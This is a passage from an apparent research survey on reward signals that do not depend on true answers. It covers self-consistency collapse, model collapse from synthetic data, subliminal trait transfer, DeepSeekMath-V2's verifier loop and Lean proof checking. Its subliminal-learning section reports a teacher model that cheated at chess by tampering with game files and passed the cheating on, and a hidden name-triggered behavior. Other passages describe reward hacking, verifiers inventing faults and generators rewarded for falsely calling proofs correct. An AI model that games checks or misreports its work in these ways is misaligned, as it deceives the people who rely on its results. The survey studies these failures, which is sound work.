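where F is the average push from the votes on one question and ⟨F⟩ is its average over all questions. The first term makes the answer to each question firmer. It weakens as N grows, because each question gets a smaller share of the training. The second term drives the shared preference and does not weaken with N.

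If the model favors different answers on different questions, ⟨F⟩ starts near zero. But while the model is still unsure, a small chance imbalance can grow into a preference shared across questions. With many questions, this preference has time to take over before the individual answers become firm, but with few it does not. Doubling λ cuts the number of questions needed for collapse to roughly a quarter.

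In one set of simulations, this threshold was about 536 questions. Above it, accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is no better than guessing, while the reward rose to nearly 1. Ding then trained a small neural network to compare sums of digits. Removing the shared preference from the network's design prevented the collapse, and restoring that preference made accuracy collapse again.

Ding also tried a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced overall. The network stopped giving the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it learned a different rule unrelated to the task. An alarm triggered only by repeated answers would have missed this failure. Ding did not test pretrained language models, so the theory is a plausible but unproven explanation of their collapse.

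### Why wrong votes can do little harm

He and colleagues also trained the model on 32 questions for which its initial majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the majority answers was right, yet the model improved on two math competitions.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains how training can tolerate wrong votes. Each update combines the changes suggested by many questions, and a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answers. The correct votes push the model in a shared direction and add up, while the wrong votes largely cancel out if their directions are unrelated.

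They tested this by comparing the update from each kind of reward with the update from true answers. A similarity of 1 means the two updates point the same way, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means they point in opposing directions.

| Reward | Share of rewards that were wrong | Similarity to the update from true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True answers, some rewards flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
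| True answers, some rewards flipped according to solution length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True answers, more rewards flipped according to solution length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

The value of 1.01 reflects estimation error. Random flips at rate f shrink the average update by a factor of 1 − 2f, as random label errors did for a simple classifier. Flips that correlate with solution length are systematic, so they do not cancel.

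This does not fully explain the result with 32 questions, because almost no correct votes were left to add up. The model may have learned something else, such as putting its answer in the expected format, which other researchers have linked to early gains. Wilson and colleagues also note that Qwen models, the family used in both experiments, can improve even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness.

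Wilson and colleagues' findings are compatible with a later collapse. They analyzed 20 steps of 256 questions each, or about 5,100 questions, whereas the model in Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO experiment had practiced on roughly 6,400 to 9,600 by the time its performance peaked. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues compared, the errors already shared a small common direction and built up slightly faster than random errors would.

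True answers also gave better results, even in this short run. On a standard set of 500 math problems, the accuracy of the model's majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with true answers.

Wilson and colleagues are less positive about frozen labels. At step 20, votes stored from the original model were nearly as accurate as current votes but delivered only 63% of the useful update, compared with 98% for current votes. Shafayat and colleagues measured accuracy over a whole run and found little difference. Both results could hold if frozen labels mainly slow learning, which may be acceptable in exchange for stability.

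### Newer methods that avoid collapse

Ye and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that training can be stable without true answers. In their method, the reward still depends on agreement, but the model is trained only on the tokens of its reasoning, not those of its final answer. The model therefore cannot raise its reward just by becoming more likely to write "1" in the answer box.

A solution's reward also changes from all-or-nothing to the share of solutions that give the same answer. To estimate this share better, the model reads pairs of its own solutions and gives a short final answer after each pair. These answers count as extra votes, so the model doesn't have to write more long solutions.

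Ye and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 math problems and tested them on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, code, instruction following and general knowledge. The table shows average scores.

| Model | Before training | Majority voting | New method | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 32.6 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
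| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

For each method that collapsed, Ye and colleagues used the version that did best on a check set, so the comparison does not depend on the collapse. The new method stayed stable for ten passes through the data, while accuracy under majority voting fell to almost zero. When the researchers let training change the answer tokens again, the collapse returned. Giving those tokens a quarter of their normal weight was safe, but half caused a gradual decline and three-quarters a rapid collapse.

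These results are evidence against He and colleagues' view that every reward of this kind inevitably leads to collapse. They had varied the usual training settings but not which tokens the model learns from. Still, ten stable passes with models of up to 7 billion parameters do not show that larger models would stay stable for longer. Even with one shortcut blocked, a model can still be rewarded for a wrong answer if most of its attempts agree on it. With Qwen2.5-7B, training on true answers kept its clearest advantage on the two AIME competitions, scoring 18.3% against 14.2% and 11.3% against 8.5%, although the margins of error overlap. Training without true answers was possible, but the researchers relied on a large check set to know that it was working.

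Other methods change which votes count. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that a common way of scaling rewards gives weak majorities too much influence. If a fraction f of the solutions agree, the push toward each of them is proportional to

√((1 − f) / f).

This is 1.7 when a quarter agree and 0.33 when 90% do. The method therefore rewards an answer only if it has a clear lead. This should remove many random errors, but a confident wrong majority would still be rewarded. Wang and colleagues also target random errors, by making smaller changes where the vote is close. Their method matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

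In *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), two models train together, each learning from the other's majority answer. Like the co-training that Blum and Mitchell proposed in 1998, this depends on the two models making different mistakes. Models from different families shared fewer errors before training than models from the same family, and they kept disagreeing more during training. The method stayed stable where ordinary voting collapsed, and it improved average scores on seven benchmarks by 3.0% to 7.9%. But if both models have the same misconception, each will reinforce it in the other.

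People can also supply correct answers to a few questions. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that doing this for well-chosen questions substantially reduced collapse. However, the tests compared ways of choosing among questions the model had already got wrong. A team without the answers would first have to find those questions, and the model's confidence is a poor guide to them.

### The case for outside checks

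He et al. conclude that rewards based on a model's own votes or confidence are useful for small sets of questions but cannot improve a model indefinitely, because they only reinforce answers that were already likely. For longer training, He et al. favor checks whose reliability does not depend on the model, such as running a program or verifying each step with a proof checker.

Many problems are much easier to check than to solve. Researchers illustrated this by training models on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination is hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. A model that checked its own solutions improved much more than one rewarded for confidence. Its checks became less accurate at around step 200, as training produced wrong solutions that passed them, but their accuracy later recovered. A version that had already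 learned to follow instructions went from solving just over 60% of puzzles to solving more than 80%.

This is good evidence that checking a solution gives a better reward than measuring confidence, but weaker evidence for outside checks, because the same model wrote and checked the solutions. An ordinary calculator program could have checked this puzzle without sharing the model's errors.

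## Models trained on text written by models

A proof checker or a calculator can test some of a language model's answers, but most of the text that models learn from can't be tested this way. More and more of this text is *synthetic data*, which is data generated by a model. Developers generate some of it because it is cheap, and collect some unknowingly from the web. Repeated training on it can make models' output less varied and less accurate. It can also give a model the habits of the model that wrote the text, even when those habits don't appear in the text.

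### How copying loses variety

*Model collapse* is the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on model-generated data. It does not depend on a reward, unlike the collapse of models rewarded for agreeing with themselves.

The simplest case is a bell curve, or Gaussian. Draw n samples from it, fit a new bell curve to them, draw n samples from the new curve, and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fit is on average a little too narrow:

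E[σ²ₖ₊₁] = ((n − 1)/n) · σ²ₖ.

With n = 100, the variance shrinks by an average of 1% per round, so after 100 rounds the expected variance is about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) of the original. A typical run ends lower, at about 13%, because a few runs with unusually large variance raise the average.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias from each variance estimate. However, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1 if the rounds continue forever. Random errors multiply from round to round, so a 10% drop followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original variance. The errors do not average out, because each round starts from the previous round's estimate, including its errors.

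Rare cases disappear first. If a phrase occurs in one document out of 1,000, a sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model that perfectly copies such a sample will never write the phrase, and neither will any model trained only on that model's output.

### The 2024 language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, which was small even then. They trained it on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens in the collection, the model then generated the next 64, which produced a synthetic dataset of the same size. They trained the next generation of the model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and repeated the process. They ran each experiment five times.

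Training on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity on the original test text from 115 to 34. At a perplexity of 34, the model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. When later generations trained only on synthetic text, they lost 20 to 28 points of this improvement. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, the loss was minor.

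The models' text also deteriorated. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued it with muddled but relevant sentences about architecture. The ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

The setup probably made the decline faster. The software searched for highly probable continuations, which favors common phrasing, instead of sampling at random. In the worse of the two conditions, the researchers also threw away all the real data after the first generation, which a developer has little reason to do.

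### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if each round adds synthetic data to the existing data instead of replacing it. They analyzed a linear model with d inputs, T new data points per round and random noise of variance σ² in each point. The first model, trained on real data, has an expected error of

c = σ²d / (T − d − 1).

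If each round's data replaces the last, the error after n rounds is c · n. If the data accumulates, the error is

c · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds c · π²/6, or about 1.64c. The table gives the error as a multiple of c. It includes a case in which each round uses only the latest model's output, but the amount grows to match the accumulated data.

| Training data | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Upper limit |
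|---|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic data, fixed amount | 10 | 100 | None |
| Latest synthetic data, growing amount | About 2.9 | About 5.2 | None |
| Original data plus all synthetic data so far | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

The result depends on keeping all the old data, because the new data in round i is then only 1/i of the total, and its random error shifts the fit by only 1/i as much. Squaring that factor gives the 1/i² in the sum. The growing-data case shows that a larger dataset is not enough if the original data is gone.

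The result also assumes that the errors are random. If each model's output also contains the same systematic error b, then by the same reasoning, replacing the data gives a total shift of 99b after 100 rounds, while accumulating it gives b · (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100), or about 4.2b. Keeping the old data greatly slows the growth of a systematic error but doesn't stop it.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. They started with a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and trained a new model from scratch in each round. Error on test stories rose when synthetic stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the old ones. Because models also wrote the starting stories, the experiment tested the value of keeping the starting data, not of human writing in particular.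 With one type of image model, error kept rising slowly even when data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse if the models are sufficiently well behaved, but that some models collapse severely even when data accumulates. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that mixing in real data does not generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. The papers disagree partly because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean error that grows without limit, whereas *Strong Model Collapse* compares a model trained on the mixture with one trained on real data alone. An error that levels off at 1.64c therefore counts as collapse only under the second definition.

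### How good a filter has to be

Developers usually filter synthetic data before training on it, using a program, a person or another model as the verifier. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how accurate the verifier must be when there are two possible labels and unlimited data. Let p be the share of synthetic labels that are wrong, φ the share of correct labels that the verifier keeps, and ψ the share of wrong labels that it keeps. The student learns the right answers if

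p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

This rearranges to (1 − p)φ > pψ, which means that the verifier must pass more correct labels than wrong ones. Suppose 70 out of 100 labels are wrong. A verifier that keeps 90% of the correct labels and 30% of the wrong ones passes 27 correct and 21 wrong, which meets the condition. If it keeps half of the wrong ones, it passes 35, and the student learns the wrong answers. The condition applies to the whole dataset, so a verifier could meet it and still pass mostly wrong answers to one kind of question.

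Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a model that predicts the eigenvalues of a matrix, a set of numbers that software can calculate exactly. After training on 200,000 correct examples, the model came within 1% of the right answer 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was that close 60.4% of the time. The candidate it rated most probable was that close only 19.2% of the time, so the model's own probabilities were not a reliable way to select a good answer.

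A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered predictions did worse than the original. Filtering the predictions with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. An imperfect verifier also helped. The new model roughly matched the original when the verifier kept every good prediction and about 54% of the bad ones.

A model that is better at a task is not necessarily a better verifier for it. Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write news summaries and a fine-tuned Llama-3 select which ones to train on. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its selection worked about as well as choosing at random. Llama-2's own selection worked better. The threshold in the formula predicted this ranking before training, but calculating the threshold requires a set of examples with known answers.

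Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that, for a linear model with enough synthetic data, repeated rounds of filtering and training move the student toward whatever the verifier treats as correct. Early rounds help by removing random errors. If the verifier is biased, the gains then level off or reverse as the student takes on the verifier's systematic error.

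They also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and improved it over 40 rounds by keeping the 10% of its images that a verifier rated most realistic. On a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, it reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real digits. But the verifier had been trained on those 60,000 digits, so the improvement relied on real data that the generator was never trained on. Gains were smaller with verifiers trained on fewer real digits, and with some of them the generator got worse.

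### Synthetic text in pretraining

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a language model's training, when it learns from a huge collection of text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of web text and synthetic text. The models had up to 3 billion parameters and used up to 200 billion tokens.

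Some of the synthetic text was web pages that a model had rewritten. With a large data budget, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same test error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text. Training only on textbook-style passages that a model wrote from scratch gave notably worse results, in a pattern that resembled model collapse. Rewritten text probably keeps more of the variety of the human writing it is based on.

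This is strong evidence that moderate amounts of synthetic text can help, at least when people wrote the original. It is weaker evidence about repeated copying, because Kang and colleagues studied only one round. The benefits also looked smaller for larger models, and the leading models of 2026 are far larger than any in the study.

### A preference hidden in number lists

A dataset can pass every quality filter and still teach something that nobody intended. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model through data that has nothing to do with the trait. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the design:

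1. Researchers give the teacher a trait, for example with a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that tells it to love owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A filter discards any output that refers to the trait or breaks the required format.
4. The student, a copy of the same starting model without the owl prompt, trains on the remaining number lists.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favorite animal. They compare its answers with those of a control student, trained on number lists from a model without the trait.

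*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in Cloud's experiment, students of the owl-loving teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the model did before training. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step solutions to math problems. Teachers trained to behave in broadly harmful ways also passed on this behavior through number lists, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

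Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that the filter removed 23% to 38% of the number lists, and that they trained each student model on 10,000 of the remaining lists.

### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that the trait generally passed from teacher to student only if both came from the same starting model or from closely matched ones. They also proved that if both start from the same model, a small enough training step to imitate the teacher, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher.

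A simplified version of the argument explains why. Let Δ be the small change to the shared model's weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each weight. A small training step to reduce this difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

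Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap cannot be negative, so even if the prompt is only about numbers, the student's weights move partly in the teacher's direction, or at least not away from it. The argument does not apply to a student with different starting weights, because its J is different.

This argument covers teachers whose weights were changed, but many experiments use only a system prompt to give the teacher a trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that such a prompt shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and that the student learns to reproduce the shift. Part of that direction is specific to each model, which would explain why the trait carries over less well to a different model.

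Later experiments suggest that transfer between different models is possible but weak. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Qwen and Llama students trained on the same million number lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers and the Llama student in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.

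### Replications and limits

Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-7B. After training on number lists from a teacher told to love a particular politician, the student named that politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. For some animals, training on numbers from a teacher that favored the animal made the Qwen student less likely to name it.

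Ordinary sentences can also pass a trait from one model to another. Gisler and colleagues had a teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals, and used another model to reject any paraphrase that changed the meaning. The student model's preference for dolphins rose by 19 points compared with a control, and by 18 points when the teacher paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins. But the effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tested, dolphins and eagles.

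The most important limit is that the effect may depend on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that in open models the effect appeared only with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, and disappeared when they trained all of the weights. LoRA needs fewer computing resources and is widely used. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, close to the 9% before training. These results make the effect look fragile. It remains unclear how the original GPT experiments worked, because OpenAI does not disclose the training method its fine-tuning service uses.

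Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that behavior more serious than a harmless animal preference can transfer. They made a teacher cheat at a computer chess game by tampering with the game's files, then trained students on number lists the teacher generated. The students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. In another test, a teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for men's names.

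In both tests, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which carry more information than the text does. Students trained on text alone needed 50 times as many examples to pick up the French habit, and the habit was weaker. Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how much this matters in commercial training.

Vo and colleagues tracked a preference for owls through ten generations, each a fresh copy of the same model trained on number lists from the previous generation. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 56% in the first generation to 21% in the tenth. They had chosen two of the three chains because their teachers produced plenty of usable data, so the preference might fade faster in other chains. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity still showed a shift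 like the original teacher's. Adding that shift to an untouched copy of the model made it mention owls, even without the prompt. A test that uses the wrong prompt could therefore miss a trait the model still has.

### Records of where data came from

Reading the training data would not have revealed these traits. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish number lists written by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from lists written by an ordinary one. It scored 0.53, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A person reading a sample would see only numbers. A more sophisticated detector might do better, but someone would first have to suspect a problem.

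Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking which model produced the data and testing that model directly may still work. Asking the teacher model about its favorite animal would have revealed its preference for owls. But in many of these experiments the teacher was an ordinary model with an unusual system prompt, so testing the model without that prompt would have found nothing. A useful record of the data's source would therefore include the exact model version, the starting model it came from, the system prompt and any filter or verifier applied to the output.

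If a developer later finds a fault in a model, such records let the developer trace every dataset the model wrote and every model trained on those datasets. They also show which students share a starting model with their teacher and so deserve closer testing. And they help prevent model collapse, because developers can keep the original data only if they can tell which data is original.

Such records mostly don't exist for text from the web. Shumailov and colleagues propose that AI developers share information about what their models have produced, and they expect text collected before language models became common to grow more valuable. Even with a complete record, people would know only which model to test. They would still have to think of the trait to test for. Asking the chess-cheating teacher about its favorite animal, for example, would have revealed nothing about the cheating.

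## Language models that grade their own work

A language model can grade an essay or a written proof, whereas a majority vote can only pick out a common final answer. The model scores its own answers or another model's against written principles or a rubric (a list of grading criteria), and the scores become rewards. Unlike a vote, it can reward the one good answer among many bad ones. But if the same model writes and grades an answer, a single misconception can affect both the answer and the grade.

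### From written principles to self-grading

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to be less harmful without any human labels for harms. People wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and a model judged answers against it, partly replacing human judgments in training. Anthropic wanted the rules behind the labels to be easier to inspect and to change without collecting new human labels. A badly worded principle, however, can affect every label, not just those from one careless annotator.

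In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write several answers to each instruction, score its own answers by following a grading prompt, and train on pairs of better and worse ones. The researchers argued that a judge trained on human preferences may be limited by human ability, and that a frozen judge cannot improve during training. After three rounds, the model was better at both following instructions and grading. It outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. AlpacaEval also uses a language model as its judge, so the result could partly reflect preferences the two judges share.

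One such preference is for long answers, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists as a known failing of learned judges. The survey also warns that a judge that stops improving leads to reward hacking. A later method, Meta-Rewarding, therefore also has the model grade its own grading. These methods mostly dealt with following instructions, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that they did poorly in mathematics.

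### A prover, a verifier and a check on the verifier

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Chinese company DeepSeek that grades its own mathematical proofs. Training on final answers had made models good at competitions where only the answer counts. But a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, for example when two mistakes cancel out, and a theorem often has no final answer to check. Models trained this way also often declared flawed proofs valid.

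DeepSeek started the loop with human grades. It collected 17,503 problems from a mathematics competition website and had an earlier model write proofs. Mathematical experts then graded a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof scored 0.

DeepSeek used these grades to train a *verifier*, a model that lists the faults in a proof and then gives it a score. If the experts' score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is

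1 − |s′ − s|.

A verifier that gives 1 to a proof the experts scored 0.5 therefore earns a reward of 0.5. The reward doesn't depend on the list of faults, so the verifier could invent a fault in a bad proof, give the proof the correct score of 0 and still earn full reward.

To close the loophole, experts also graded a set of the verifier's analyses. DeepSeek trained a *meta-verifier* on those grades to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the verifier's score. It then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so an invented fault could reduce the reward to zero.

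The meta-verifier's average quality rating for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's own scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the verifier had just been trained to raise this rating, the increase shows that training worked as designed, but it is weak evidence that an expert would find fewer invented faults.

The third model, the *generator*, writes a proof and then assesses it. DeepSeek added the self-assessment because a generator asked to do both at once tended to call its proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. For output in the required format, the generator's reward is

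0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · q,

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score, and q is the meta-verification score for the self-assessment. The table shows the reward when q is 1.

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

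A generator that reports a fatal flaw in its proof receives a reward of 0.24 instead of 0, provided the verifier has also found the flaw. If the verifier has missed it and scored the proof 1, reporting the flaw lowers the reward from 1 to at most 0.76. Training then favors falsely claiming that the proof is correct, so a blind spot in the verifier can spread to the generator's proofs and self-assessments.

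### Automatic labels replace the experts

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed more time to find them. DeepSeek first gave the experts several verifier analyses of each proof to work from. It then automated the whole procedure:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the software collects m meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm the fault.
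3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score, the proof receives that score. If no reported fault survives, the proof receives 1. In all other cases, the software discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

This procedure can find errors that a majority vote would miss. Suppose each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a certain flaw, and the meta-verifications always confirm a real one. A majority of 64 analyses would almost certainly pass the proof. If one valid analysis is enough (k = 1), the procedure misses the flaw only when all 64 analyses do, about 0.1% of the time (0.9⁶⁴). But more analyses won't help with a kind of flaw the verifier never recognizes.

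The generator and verifier are also closely related. In each round, DeepSeek trained the verifier first and then used it as the starting point for the generator. From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that had learned both tasks. Because of this closed loop, the two models could easily share misconceptions.

In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced human annotation entirely. Shao and colleagues write that quality checks found the labels "aligned well with expert judgments", but they don't report the rate of agreement. That rate would matter most for proofs labeled 1, because a flawed proof with that label would teach the verifier to accept the flaw.

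### What the experts checked

Experts did grade the finished system's best proofs. To produce them, the model wrote 64 proofs for each problem and checked each proof 64 times. It then revised the most promising proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks.

| Test | Problems | Who graded the proofs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 6 | Experts | 5 solved |
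| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 6 | Experts | 4 solved, partial credit for 1 |
| Putnam 2024 (US undergraduates) | 12 | Experts | 11 solved, 118 of 120 points |
| DeepSeek's own set, at the level of a Chinese school contest | 91 | The system's verifier | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects |

The olympiad results were good enough for gold medals, and the best human score on that Putnam was 90. These results are strong evidence that training on largely machine-made grades produced real skill. The comparison on DeepSeek's own problems is weaker evidence, because the verifier that graded the proofs had also supplied the training rewards. DeepSeek's test of repeated revision has the same weakness, since the finding that proofs improved over up to eight attempts also relies on the verifier's grades.

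All 20 fully solved contest problems had proofs that passed all 64 checks, so the verifier could recognize good proofs. It is harder to tell how often it would pass a bad one, because experts found fault with the final proofs of only four problems. As with the learned judges of robot video, passing bad work is likely to do the most harm in training.

### A proof checker as the labeler

A *formal proof* spells out every step in a language that software can check against the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that people could in theory check the steps by hand, but there are usually too many. Lean is a widely used language for such proofs. A small program called the *kernel* accepts or rejects each proof.

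In training, an accepted proof can earn a reward of 1 and any other attempt 0. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned this way, by trying to prove formal statements and training on the proofs that Lean accepted. Lean's kernel is an independent signal because it isn't trained with the model and checks logic instead of how convincing an argument sounds. It also applies the same rules as the model improves, whereas DeepSeek had to keep retraining its verifier.

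The drawback is that the model must write every step formally. Shao and colleagues note that AlphaProof reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad but needed intensive computation. Seed-Prover, a later system that works with Lean, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, as many as DeepSeekMath-V2 solved with ordinary written proofs.

Proof checkers also let people rely on proofs that are too long to read. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the release consisted of a four-page note and the Lean code, with no paper. The code has about 17 million lines, which would take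 a person working 2,000 hours a year about 24 years to read at ten seconds per line.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, and human experts review what goes into it. The communities had established four things:

- Mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, according to experts in Lean and number theory.
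- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- The proof is valid, according to Lean's kernel and several other checkers.

Software did nearly all of this work, but people had to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.

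Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second checker accepted the roughly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results that the main theorems depend on. Rubinstein ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so related AI systems helped with both the proof and the check. But ordinary programs determined whether the proof passed, and anyone can rerun the published scripts.

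On November 25, a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed Rubinstein's checks. A proof checker can establish that a result is true well before people understand it. Mathematicians still lack a complete explanation of why this proof works. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with AI help, still depends on 13 intermediate claims that it does not fully prove.

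### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but the statement itself can be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, although it has no valid proof.

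People would probably notice a mistake of this kind when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally adds a condition that no numbers satisfy, the theorem becomes trivially true and the kernel correctly accepts a short proof. A model that writes its own statements and earns a reward for each accepted proof could learn to produce such statements. The checker would still be reliable, but the model would choose which statements it checked, much as the self-play model of Chauhan and colleagues wrote its own answer key.

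The Riemann proof was well protected against this error. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement of the hypothesis 16 months earlier, as part of their work on Mathlib. The statement was short and built on a reviewed library, so experts could examine it, and Alpöge and Claude had to prove that exact statement.

Other statements need far more human checking. According to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry in algebra. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of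 the most unusual groups. By far the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had proved it.

The formal statement may also be correct but cover less than readers assume. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

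Even if the formal theorem matches the written one, the proofs may differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument to make it compile. They report that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written one. Such a mismatch doesn't undermine the formal theorem, but it would matter to a developer using Lean to label written proofs like DeepSeekMath-V2's, because a flawed proof could be labeled "correct" if the translation had repaired it.

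### Can a false proof get past the checker?

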